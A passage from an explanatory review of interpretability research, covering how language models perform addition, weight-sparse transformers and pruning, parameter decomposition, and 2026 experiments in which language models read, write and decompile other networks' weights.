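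The same "6 plus 9" feature is active in texts that don't look like arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995. A volume's year is its number plus 1959, and 36 + 1959 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", Haiku predicted 1998 instead.

### The method the model describes

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had obtained 95. It replied that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The graph they computed for the 95 in this conversation contained the same features as before and no step corresponding to the carrying that Haiku described.

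Their explanation is that the model learns to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learns to explain addition by imitating the explanations in its training text, most of which are people's descriptions of the method taught at school. It adds using whatever method training produced in its weights. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a model produces its explanation through a further computation that starts from the answer already given, and this computation is not guaranteed to use the activations that led to the answer.

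The change from 95 to 98 is consistent with carrying, since written addition of 39 and 59 also gives 98. Better evidence against carrying is that the rough-size path stayed active when the last-digit path was shut down, whereas written addition can't produce the tens digit until the carry is known. A more direct test would be to insert the last-digit activity from 31 + 52, which has no carry, into 36 + 59. Written addition would then give 83, because the tens would be 3 + 5 with no carry. Combining a rough size near 92 with a last digit of 3 would give 93.

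An explanation that gets the steps wrong may still help predict a model's behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that seeing a model's explanations made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points more accurate at predicting its answers. Haiku's description of carrying would pass this kind of test, because anyone who followed it would get the same sums as Haiku whenever Haiku is right. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) studies whether further training can make models describe their internal steps correctly, and whether a model can describe itself better than other models can.

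### Whether the accounts conflict

| Account | Models | What it describes | Main evidence from interventions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helix | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B | Waves in the residual stream | The fitted helix has 86% of the effect of the real activations in GPT-J |
| Bag of heuristics | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 3 8B and 70B | Individual hidden units | Removing the units relevant to a problem reduces accuracy almost to zero in Pythia |
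| Attribution graph | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Transcoder features | Suppressing "ends in 6" changes 95 to 98 |

GPT-J and Pythia appear in both of the first two rows, so differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement. Much of it disappears when we look at a single hidden unit. Suppose a unit receives the wave cos(2π(a + b − 5)/10), which equals 1 when the sum ends in 5, about 0.81 when it ends in 4 or 6, and less otherwise. If the unit is active only when the wave is above 0.9, it is active exactly when the sum ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark would describe this unit as a wave of period 10, and Nikankin and colleagues would describe it as a rule about remainders. If the wave has a longer period, applying a threshold gives a rule about a range of sums.

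According to *Close enough?* (2026), a 2024 study had already found signs of the same division of labour in a fine-tuned GPT-2, whose MLPs used slow waves to approximate the size of an answer and whose attention layers used fast waves for remainders.

Ameisen and colleagues regard the helix account as complementary to theirs. They also found features that it doesn't cover, such as one for numbers that start with 95. Their results broadly agree with the bag of heuristics, but their attribution graphs also show how the heuristics are connected, so Ameisen and colleagues call the result a "graph of heuristics".

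More recent work indicates that, at least in Llama 3.1 8B, the model for which the helix account was weakest, descriptions based on waves, hidden units and transcoder features involve largely the same components. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) traces the model's addition to just 28 hidden units, which write to waves of several periods. The model also uses this mechanism for hours, days and months. To find the month six months after August, it would first compute 8 + 6 = 14 and then convert 14 into February. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that, in three transcoders for this model, the features with a strong effect on addition correspond to the same hidden units. Removing those features' contributions reduced accuracy on addition from 94.3% to 30.6%.

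The two accounts still disagree on one point. In the helix account, the model computes a representation of the sum, and later layers read the answer from it. Nikankin and colleagues instead describe independent rules that each promote certain answers. To distinguish these possibilities, a researcher could run GPT-J on 36 + 59 and replace only the helix for 95 at layer 19 with the helix for 47. If the later layers depend on that helix, the model should answer 47 about as confidently as usual. If many hidden units apply their rules directly to 36 and 59, they should continue to favour 95.

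The evidence suggests that GPT-J uses a shared representation. After layer 18, the inputs to the important hidden units depend mostly on the sum and much less on the separate numbers. It is less clear whether Llama uses one too. Finding waves in another model would not settle this, since *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows that models can represent numbers similarly and still differ fundamentally in functional structure.

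### Longer sums and multiplication

None of this explains how a model adds numbers that are too long for one token. The model then has to write the answer from left to right, although carries move from right to left. In 347 + 285 + 199 = 831, the hundreds digits add up to 6, so to start with an 8, the model must account for a carry of 2 from columns it has not yet written.

*The Shape of Addition* (2026) studies sums of several numbers. Just before a model writes a digit, its activations form ten clusters, one per digit. Within each cluster, they are arranged in layers according to the incoming carry, and errors are most common in the zones between clusters. *Close enough?* reports a similar finding for ten-digit sums, where wrong digits tend to be off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal over a boundary. These findings suggest that the models represent the carry internally.

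However, evidence for an internal carry is easy to misread. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tested whether a Llama model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and interventions at first seemed to locate the carry in the model's middle layers. But the carry was perfectly correlated with the tens digit of the answer in the test problems, and *MIB* suggests that the interventions had probably found that digit instead.

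*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) describes separate circuits for the ones, tens and hundreds digits, and tests whether the ones-digit circuit passes on the carry. The test takes the sum 347 + 231 = 578 and overwrites the ones-digit circuit with activity from a sum that ends in 2 and produces a carry. An answer of 582 would mean that the ones-digit circuit passes on the carry, and 572 would mean that the carry is handled elsewhere.

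Language models can also write out a long sum column by column, so the carry appears in the text and the model can use it in later steps. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) changes the written carry but not the digits. If a column contains 6 and 8 and the incoming carry is 1, a model that uses the carry should write 15, and one that ignores it should write 14.

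Multiplication is harder, because a digit in the middle of the answer depends on many digits of both factors. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) concludes that transformers do not learn these long-range dependencies under standard training. A model trained with implicit chain of thought, which gradually removes the written steps from the training examples, did learn them. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues that long-range dependencies are not inherent in multiplication. It attributes the difficulty to the way the calculation is laid out, because each step of the written method taught at school involves only two digits and a carry.

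A small transformer trained on four-digit multiplication supports the view that layout matters. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) put a space before every digit of the answer, and the network stored the carry for each digit at the position of the space before it. According to the paper, this doesn't contradict the heuristics found in pretrained models, because their training data never forced them to carry systematically. That would explain why Haiku can describe carrying without doing it, but an experiment on a small network can't confirm what a commercial model's training data required.

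## Language models trained to have few non-zero weights

GPT-J and Haiku were not trained to be readable, so researchers had to fit waves, rules or an auxiliary network to their activations before they could describe how the models add. Another approach is to train a network so that its weights are easier to read.

### Superposition

Superposition is a leading explanation for why ordinary weights are hard to read. A network in superposition represents more features than it has hidden units by spreading each feature over several units. A feature is anything the network tracks, such as whether a token is inside a string.

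Suppose two hidden units have to represent three features. The network can assign the features three directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, the units hold (1, 0). The dot products of this vector with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a rectifier sets the two negative values to zero. If all three features are present equally, the directions add up to zero, so the units hold the same values as when no feature is present. The scheme therefore works only if features rarely occur together.

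The first unit responds to all three features, so no single label fits it. A later unit that reads along (1, 0) to detect the first feature also has a useless connection of −0.5 to each of the other two. An article in the online series Transformer Circuits Thread calls such connections interference weights. They can make two features look related even if the features never interact on real text.

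How much superposition obscures is debatable. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the hidden units of ordinary MLPs are as sparse a set of features as the units of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that researchers train to separate activations into features.

### Training with most weights at zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe training small language models at OpenAI with nearly all weights set to zero. A hidden unit with only a few connections can't easily help represent many features. After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began by keeping all the weights and gradually kept fewer, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight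 in 1,000 is nonzero.

The models resemble GPT-2. Most have eight layers and a residual stream with 2,048 coordinates, or channels. One table, which adjusts the logits based only on the latest token, is exempt from the limit on non-zero weights, so the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens commonly follow which. The models were trained on 35 billion tokens of Python code generated by two OpenAI models, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code.

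Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 tasks in which a model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model closes a list with `]` or `]]`. In another, it follows a variable's name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable is a set or a string.

To find the circuit for a task, they pruned the model. The nodes are the hidden units, the attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. The edges are the non-zero weights between nodes. As in Huang and colleagues' pruning, a training procedure switched off as many nodes as it could, but here it had to keep the loss on the task low. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the correct token. A switched-off node stays at its average value over the training data.

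At any given task loss, the circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense (ordinary) model that predicted its training data equally well. When Gao and colleagues removed only the circuit for a task, the model's performance on that task collapsed.

### The closing quotation mark

In Python, a string that begins with a double quotation mark must end with one, and the same holds for single quotation marks. The task uses strings that follow an opening parenthesis, so the model reads `("` or `('` as one token and must later predict `")` or `')`. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

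| Edges | From | To |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | The two channels that hold `("` and `('` | Two hidden units in the first MLP |
| 2 | The two hidden units | A "quote detector" channel and a "quote type" channel |
| 1 | The detector channel | The key of a later attention head |
| 1 | The type channel | The value of the same head |
| 1 | The head's value | A channel that feeds the logits |

(The table follows the paper's verbal description and assumes that each hidden unit reads both opening tokens and writes to one channel. This gives the published totals.)

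The detector channel is positive at either opening token. The type channel is positive at `("` and negative at `('`. The last position always sends out the same positive query, so it attends to whichever position has a high detector value and copies the type from there. In simplified notation, the algorithm is:

```
is_quote   = elementwise(tokens: 1 for (" or (', otherwise 0)
quote_type = elementwise(tokens: +1 for (", −1 for (', otherwise 0)
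copied     = aggregate(quote_type, positions where is_quote = 1)
prediction = ") if copied > 0, otherwise ')
```

For `print("hello`, the detector is 1 only at the second token, where the type is +1. The head copies +1 to the last position, and the model predicts `")`.

Gao and colleagues are confident that the model closes strings this way on the task's inputs, but the pseudocode does not cover Python in general. For example, if the text also contained an earlier string with the other kind of quotation mark, `copied` would average the two types and could be zero.

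Gao and colleagues checked some of the nodes on the full range of training data. One node that carries the head's output was positive inside double-quoted strings, negative inside single-quoted ones and near zero elsewhere, but they chose it as a particularly clean example. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges connected to its two hidden units and its attention channels. Because there are so few other connections, they think someone could have found the circuit without knowing the task.

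### Counting brackets, and what remains unexplained

The circuit that chooses between `]` and `]]` first marks every opening bracket. An attention head then averages these marks over the whole text, and the model uses the average as the nesting depth. A second head makes `]]` more likely only if this depth is above a threshold.

An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. One opening bracket among 6 tokens gives 0.17, while two among 20 give only 0.10, so a long nested list can have a lower average than a short flat one. Huang and colleagues' bracket network avoids this by comparing its averages with the share of a start marker. Because their circuit has no such correction, Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. They also made the model predict `]]` for a flat list by putting an unmatched bracket in a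 comment before the list.

This explanation covers six channels, which have 283 edges to the rest of the model. It omits another 11 attention channels and 48 hidden units, which have a further 1,217 edges. Some of the omitted components seem to duplicate or amplify the depth signal, and Gao and colleagues compensated for removing them by rescaling two activations. They think this circuit would be hard to trace without data from the task.

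The explanation is less certain for a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable called `current` is a set or a string. One attention head seems to copy the variable's name to the place where the code defines it, and a later head uses the name to find that place and retrieve the type. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes such explanations as partial but still predictive of the model's behaviour.

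The researchers interpreted only these three circuits by hand. They chose circuits that seemed simple, and each took about a day's work.

### What sparsity costs

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant makes circuits smaller and predictions better. However, Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this as an unsolved problem.

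Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. This is partly because graphics processors multiply matrices in large solid blocks, which scattered non-zero weights don't fit. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models of this kind are unlikely ever to match the most capable dense ones.

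### Circuits that pruning can invent

In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models again usually had smaller circuits than dense ones, but on one of three tasks the difference was small and only some of the sparse models showed it.

Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, which was to follow a man's name with "is" and a woman's name with "when" where "he" and "she" would make sense. About 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 for the sensible version. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do something else.

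Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first name. The two names always had opposite genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could succeed by matching the pronoun to the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The full model was right 89% of the time when the names had opposite genders and 81% of the time when they had the same gender, so it can't simply have been choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Drori pruned the model 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target loss. Many of the resulting circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability when both names had the same gender.

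Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. Drori also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of to their averages, which gives smaller and perhaps less faithful circuits. Drori's criticism matters more for the 16-fold difference in size, which depends mainly on pruning, than for the quotation-mark circuit, whose nodes Gao and colleagues also tested by patching.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without pruning the model. They set a single weight to zero, record where in a body of text the predictions change, and have a language model write short Python functions that describe those places. A weight passes if a function captures at least 75% of its effect on new text while returning true at no more than half of all positions. Of the non-zero MLP weights they sampled, 15% passed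 reliably in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in Drori's. The figures were 1.5% for a dense model with the same architecture as Drori's and 0.4% for Pythia-70m, a small dense language model. Sparse training seems to make weights more readable, but most non-zero weights still have no such description. The functions also show only where a weight matters, not what it contributes to the calculation.

### Transformers trained as programs

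An older approach restricts the form of a network's operations instead of the number of its weights. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers whose residual stream consists of separate named variables. Each attention head reads particular variables, selects one position and writes its result to a new variable. These choices are gradual enough during training for the usual training methods to work. Afterwards, each choice becomes definite, and the network can be converted automatically into a Python program.

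Such a program has the same outputs as the finished network by construction, so nobody has to look for a circuit. However, the network can learn only what this restricted form can express. A program can still be long and confusing, but other software can analyse it. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) cites a tool that translates these programs into logical formulas for an automatic theorem prover to check.

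### Splitting the weights of a trained model

Parameter decomposition works on a network that has already been trained. It expresses each weight matrix as a sum of matrices, called parts here. Each part reads one direction in the activations and writes one direction in the output.

A matrix has many such decompositions. For example, the 2 × 2 matrix that doubles both of its inputs, x and y, is the sum of a part that doubles x and a part that doubles y. It is also the sum of a part that writes x + y to both outputs and a part that writes x − y to the first output and y − x to the second. If exactly one input is non-zero at a time, as in (3, 0) or (0, 5), the first decomposition uses only one part on each input, while the second uses both. Parameter decomposition looks for a decomposition that uses as few parts as possible on each input.

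An early version of parameter decomposition, from January 2025, needed too much computation and was too sensitive to its settings for all but very small networks. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the computation but still tested the method mainly on toy models. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, decomposed everything except the embeddings and final matrix of a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. The result has about 10,000 parts in use, of which an average of 205 matter at each token.

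Bushnaq and colleagues' method addresses the weakness that Drori found in pruning. Suppose one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a pruning method could discard them although the model uses both. Bushnaq and colleagues count a part as unnecessary only if it can be removed in any combination with other unnecessary parts. They can't try every combination, so during training they remove random combinations and also search for the most damaging ones.

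The decomposed model still performs considerably worse than the original. With only the necessary parts running, its loss is 2.94, compared with 2.71 for the original, which had reached about 2.94 after 12% of its training. A search for damaging combinations that runs longer than the one used in training also finds some that completely destroy the output. Bushnaq and colleagues say that complete resistance to such a search might not be desirable.

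Two later methods reach larger models, though only one matrix at a time:

| Method | Largest model decomposed as a whole | Largest model with one matrix decomposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bushnaq and colleagues | 67 million weights | None in their paper |
| Cao and colleagues | GPT-2 small | Qwen-3-8B |
| Yan and colleagues | GPT-2 small, after fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-27B |

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, tie each part to a feature of the activations and train the parts to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from. They test whether a part is coherent by giving a language model four texts in which the part is active and one from a different part, and asking it to pick the odd one out. For a matrix in Qwen-3-8B, the language model picked correctly 57% of the time with their parts and 22% with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method (chance is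 20%). But Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the parts add up to the original weights and that unnecessary parts can be removed in any combination. Their parts are easier to label, but there is less reason to think they are the model's own mechanisms.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a weight matrix with the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros. This gives an existing model some of the sparse connections that Gao and colleagues had to train a model from scratch to get. On single matrices, the method matched the accuracy of competing methods with less than 1% of their data. Replacing all the attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small caused small errors to accumulate, so Yan and colleagues had to fine-tune the new weights.

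### Whether a sparse model explains a dense one

A sparse model is a different network from the dense models people use, so an explanation of one may not hold for the other. This is a serious objection. When Zhong and colleagues changed only the strength of attention in modular addition networks, the networks switched from the Pizza algorithm to the Clock algorithm, and forcing 999 of every 1,000 weights to zero is a much bigger change.

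Gao and colleagues hope that sparse and dense models share circuit patterns, so that researchers can learn the patterns from sparse models and look for them in dense ones. They found that both kinds of model have difficulty with largely the same tokens, but this similarity in behaviour is little evidence that the algorithms are similar. They also predicted from the sparse circuit that long nested lists would mislead the model, and found that such lists mislead dense models of similar ability too. This is better evidence because it suggests that the dense models also average over brackets, though other methods of counting might fail on long lists as well.

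They also trained a sparse model alongside a fixed dense one to try to connect the two. Before every attention and MLP layer, a *bridge* translates activations between the models in both directions. Part of the training teaches the sparse model to reproduce the dense model's output in mixed runs, which begin in one model and end in the other.

In one experiment, both models had four layers and the prompt contained a double-quoted string. The researchers set the sparse model's "quote type" channel to the value it would have for a single-quoted string and used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark rose steeply. A similar change, from a line beginning with `return` to one beginning with `while`, had a weaker effect on the probability of a colon.

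These results show that a channel in the sparse model can locate information that the dense model uses, but not that the dense model computes this information through the same edges. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary, and they consider it infeasible to interpret a whole frontier model this way. They suggest training bridged sparse models on a narrow but important range of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. They also acknowledge that more capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

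## Language models that read other networks' weights

Gao and colleagues needed about a day of manual work for each circuit they interpreted, and they first had to train special networks. A language model that could read an ordinary network's weights as text and state the algorithm they implement would remove the need for both.

On 2 November 2026, Takehi, Teoh, Zhang and Khattab of MIT claimed in the blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that GPT-6 Astra can read and write the weights of other networks. They used Astra, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in September 2026, without further training. Other researchers repeated and extended the experiments within weeks. Their reports are preprints and working notes, and many of the results come from fewer than five runs.

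### What Astra could use in each experiment

*Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) summarises eight experiments that the MIT group reported. Astra had only the numbers in some experiments. In others it could also analyse the weights with Python or test the network's behaviour.

| Task | What Astra could use | Reported result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name the game that each of four networks plays | Numbers only | 4 of 4 |
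| Name the shape that each of three image generators draws | Numbers only | 3 of 3 |
| Name the training language and the copying heads of three small language models | Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads right in all three models |
| Pick the sycophantic model (one that agrees with whatever the user suggests) from a pair | Python | 0 of 4 |
| The same, with attention patterns | Python and runs that return attention patterns | 3 of 3 pairs |
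| Repair a network that drives a car into a ramp and stalls | Numbers only, one reply | Success in all 1,024 test episodes |
| Write networks for three video games | Rules and source code, one reply | Better than networks trained for 100 million steps |
| Write a network for Go on a small board | Python and 0 to 50 forward passes | With 50, better than a trained network of equal size |
| Repair the language model Qwen3.5-0.8B | Python and up to 50 forward passes | Score on a mathematics test up from 7.9% to 48.1% |

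"Forward pass" has an unusual meaning here. One pass is a batch of 128 complete games in the Go experiment and an average of about 64 practice problems in the Qwen experiment, so fifty passes give a lot of feedback.

*Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites Matthew Honnibal's objection that the phrase "natively reading weights" covers very different set-ups. Only three of the experiments work from raw weights alone, and every experiment on a language model uses Python. The MIT group also ran most conditions only once.

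### A picture in the first layer

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated the first experiment with Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Each model saw four networks three times each and named the right game all 12 times. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each weight matrix, both models' accuracy fell to chance. Shuffling preserves the network's size and the values of its weights, so the models must have used the arrangement of the weights.

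In these networks, the arrangement is close to a picture. The board is a 10 × 10 grid, and each kind of object, such as the player's piece or the obstacles, has its own set of 100 inputs, one per cell. The prompt labels these sets. An input is 0 when its cell doesn't contain that kind of object. Training changes an input's outgoing weights only when the input is not zero, so if the player never enters a cell, the weights from that cell's player input keep their small starting values.

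Suppose the starting weights are about 0.05 and the trained ones about 0.5. Each input has 32 weights, one for each unit in the first hidden layer. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 0.28 for an unvisited cell and 2.8 for a visited one. Plotting this value as a shade of colour for each of the 100 cells shows where the player has been. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks, the plot shows a row along the bottom. In Pong it shows a column, and in Pac-Man the corridors of the maze. Goworek and colleagues credit Sean Goedecke with showing that a few lines of code can produce these pictures, which people can also read.

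The game's name also provides little information about the network's algorithm. A network that keeps the paddle under the ball and one that calculates where the ball will land would both get the label "Breakout".

To find out whether Astra reads more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three further games and asked about each one three times:

| Game | What Astra recovered | What it missed |
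| --- | --- | --- |
| A falling asteroid must hit a spaceship that patrols the bottom row and shoots at it | The goal on the bottom row, the moving hazards, and that "up" has no effect | That the ship fires the hazards |
| Whac-A-Mole, in which the "do nothing" action hits a mole | The nine holes, and that some of them hold something dangerous | How the player hits a mole |
| A shooter that stays on the middle row, where "up" and "down" fire shots | The row and, in one run of three, that "up" and "down" fire | That a missed shot comes back from the other side of the board |

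Astra named Whac-A-Mole in all three runs. An earlier network with much less training had used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six, so it was not simply recalling the game. Astra called the asteroid game Frogger every time, although its description of the game was almost right. It mostly missed the effect of each action, which an algorithmic description of the network would have to include, since all the network does is choose actions.

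### Guesses from familiar tasks

Kundu trained networks on four Atari games, replacing the picture with the console's 128 bytes of memory, which have no spatial layout, and gave the weights to Opus 5.5. It identified Pong and Freeway in all five attempts each, Breakout in four of five and Ms. Pac-Man in none. For Pong and Breakout, it found the bytes with unusually large weights, then matched them to published lists of what each byte stores. This second step relied on recalling the lists, not on reading the weights. For Ms. Pac-Man, it also found the important bytes but did not recall a list that matched them.

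Another of Kundu's experiments shows how strongly a network's shape can influence the answer. He trained networks on four simple control tasks and added unused inputs and outputs so that all four had the same shape. The first version had eight inputs and four outputs, the shape of a well-known task called LunarLander, and Opus 5.5 answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. When he changed the shape to ten inputs and five outputs, which matches a different benchmark, Opus 5.5 named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. In the other seven it identified the unused inputs and named the right task every time, so the weights did contain the answer.

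*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested Opus 5.5 on image classifiers with about 125,000 weights. The model received every weight as text and had no tools. One classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Opus 5.5 named the collection and found that the output layer's weights separate the four vehicle classes (0, 1, 8 and 9 in the usual numbering) from the six animal classes.

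Ahmed then renumbered the outputs so that the vehicles were at 2, 4, 5 and 7, which leaves the network's calculations and accuracy unchanged. Opus 5.5 found the split in its new place, so it was reading the weights. But it still named the outputs by the usual numbering, in which 2, 4, 5 and 7 are bird, deer, dog and horse. It interpreted nine pairs of classes, all incorrectly. For example, it labelled the automobile and truck outputs as deer and horse.

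The test on renumbered outputs was a single run, but other results support the same conclusion. Ahmed trained a satellite image classifier that was right 99.57% of the time, and Opus 5.5 described it as a classifier of animal photographs. Opus 5.5 correctly linked a feature for dark green to one output, but it called that output "frog" when the output stood for trees.

Opus 5.5 was good at calculations that needed only a few steps. It worked out that one network's training had stopped after about three updates. The software keeps running averages that start at 1 and retain 90% of their old value at each update, so values near 0.9³, or 0.729, suggest three updates in which the new data added almost nothing. To identify trees, the model would have had to follow a signal through several layers of multiplications. Ahmed accepts that this may be infeasible for any reader without a calculator,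 so the experiment does not show what a model with Python could do.

### Finding copying heads with Python

Another of Kundu's experiments gives the best evidence that a language model can find part of an algorithm in trained weights. He trained three small transformers to predict Python code, romanised Japanese and English one character at a time. He then removed the embeddings and the final matrix and gave Opus 5.5 the remaining 7.1 million weights. Opus could multiply the weight matrices together in Python but could not run any part of the network.

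The task was to find the copying heads, the induction heads discussed earlier. Opus 5.5 multiplied each head's Q by its K and its V by its O, as the D-RASP translation does. It then looked for pairs in which a later head searches for information that an earlier head stored about the preceding token. To check the answers, Kundu ran the complete models on repeated strings of random characters and measured how much each head attended to the character it should copy.

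Opus 5.5 named the strongest copying head in all 15 runs. Every head it named had a higher measured score than every head it left out. It was less good at deciding how many heads to name, and for the Python and English models it included some that hardly copy. When asked for the training language, it answered "English" all 15 times.

The prompt did not suggest a method. Opus 5.5 used one that interpretability researchers had published in 2021, as Astra had in the MIT experiment. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, described Astra's results as surprisingly capable interpretability research of an established kind, which would mean that the models do what a person with the same tools would do.

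The sycophancy experiment gave a less clear result. Astra had failed to identify the sycophantic model from the weights in four attempts, while Opus 5.5 succeeded in six of six. But Kundu also gave Opus 5.5 the embeddings and vocabulary, which Astra may not have had, and the six attempts covered only three pairs of models. Opus 5.5 based its choice on heads that copy answer labels such as "A" or "1". The heads it named failed Kundu's test, which checks whether a head attends much more to the user's suggestion in the sycophantic model. When Opus 5.5 could see attention patterns, it named different heads, and those passed in all six runs.

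### Writing a strategy as weights

Networks that language models write look quite different from trained ones. In CartPole, a standard control task, a network must balance a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. Kundu gave Opus 5.5 the rules and an empty network with 4,610 weights. One of its networks has only six weights that are not zero, and they compute a single sum:

s = position + 1.7 · speed + 19 · angle + 3.5 · turning speed

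The network pushes right if s is positive and left if it is negative. Suppose the cart is 0.1 to the right of the centre, the pole leans 0.05 to the left, and nothing is moving. Then s = 0.1 − 0.95 = −0.85, so the network pushes left and moves the cart back under the pole. All three networks that Opus 5.5 wrote for this task reached the maximum score. The formula is a type of controller found in engineering textbooks, and Kundu found known controllers in every network that Opus 5.5 wrote or repaired without being able to test it.

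For Breakout, the MIT group reported that a network written by Astra scored 517, compared with 25 for a network trained with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error. Goworek and colleagues obtained scores of 514, 550 and 307 from three new networks. They think the trained network was a weak opponent, since another group has reported scores of about 680 for a better-tuned version of PPO. (The two scores may not be directly comparable.)

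Goworek and colleagues asked Astra for networks that play mirrored and upside-down versions of Breakout, and these networks scored 515 on average. The network for the normal game scored almost nothing on either version, so Astra had not memorised a Breakout network.

Goworek and colleagues also asked older models to write the same strategies as Python programs. Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, but its networks scored only about 31. Astra's networks score half to two thirds as much as its programs. The new ability is therefore mainly to translate a program into weights, which compilers such as Tracr do mechanically.

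Where no simple program solves the task, the written networks do much worse. Without seeing any images, Astra wrote three networks to recognise handwritten digits, and they averaged 50% accuracy. Matching each image to the closest average digit image gives 82% accuracy, and a trained network of the same size reaches 97%.

### Decompiling a written network

Goworek and colleagues then reversed the process by giving one of Astra's Breakout networks to Astra and to Opus 5.5 and asking each for a Python program that does the same thing. Both models also had the game's rules and source code, and could analyse the weights with Python. They were told not to run the network or simulate the game, and another agent later checked and found that they had complied. Astra took about four minutes and Opus 5.5 about six.

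Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested, and over 1,000 games they had the same average score, 502.9. They follow the same plan:

1. Two hidden units track which way the ball is moving.
2. Four hidden units predict the column where it will land, allowing for bounces off the walls.
3. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column.

The network ignores the bricks. The plan also matches the one Astra described when it wrote the network, so we can check this description against what Astra intended, which is impossible for a trained network.

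The models also decompiled other models' networks, which scored 336, 14 and 1, and the resulting programs reproduced those networks' mistakes. When given no information about the game, they still produced programs with the same outputs as Astra's network. They were therefore not just writing a sensible Breakout program and relying on the network to play sensibly.

However, the network was unusually easy to decompile. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer do anything. The weights into the second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000, which makes its units act like switches. For example, a unit in one of Kundu's written networks computes tanh(1000v), where v is a speed and tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. For speeds of 0.01 and −0.01, it returns almost exactly 1 and −1, so it records only the direction. With a weight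 of 0.08 instead of 1,000, it would return about 0.0008 and −0.0008, so its value would also depend on how fast the object moves.

The median weight size in a Breakout network trained with PPO is 0.08, and the network uses nearly all of its weights. The experiment shows that a program written as weights can be turned back into a program. It does not show that a trained network can be decompiled this way, because language models wrote all the decompiled networks.

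The 49,189 states are also only a sample. Because the switches in Astra's network are always fully on or off, its programs match it even on boards that can't occur in the game. The units in Opus 5.5's network have weights of only 3 and −3, and an exact translation into rules holds only for boards that can occur. Researchers who want to certify such a program would have to prove that it agrees with the network on every board. Formal verifiers handle much larger networks, so a proof seems feasible for one with 815 non-zero weights.

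### The repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B

The most widely reported result was the repair of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model from Alibaba. The model reasons in writing before it answers, and it often gets stuck repeating itself. In 93% of its attempts at MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, it was still writing when it reached the limit of 32,768 tokens.

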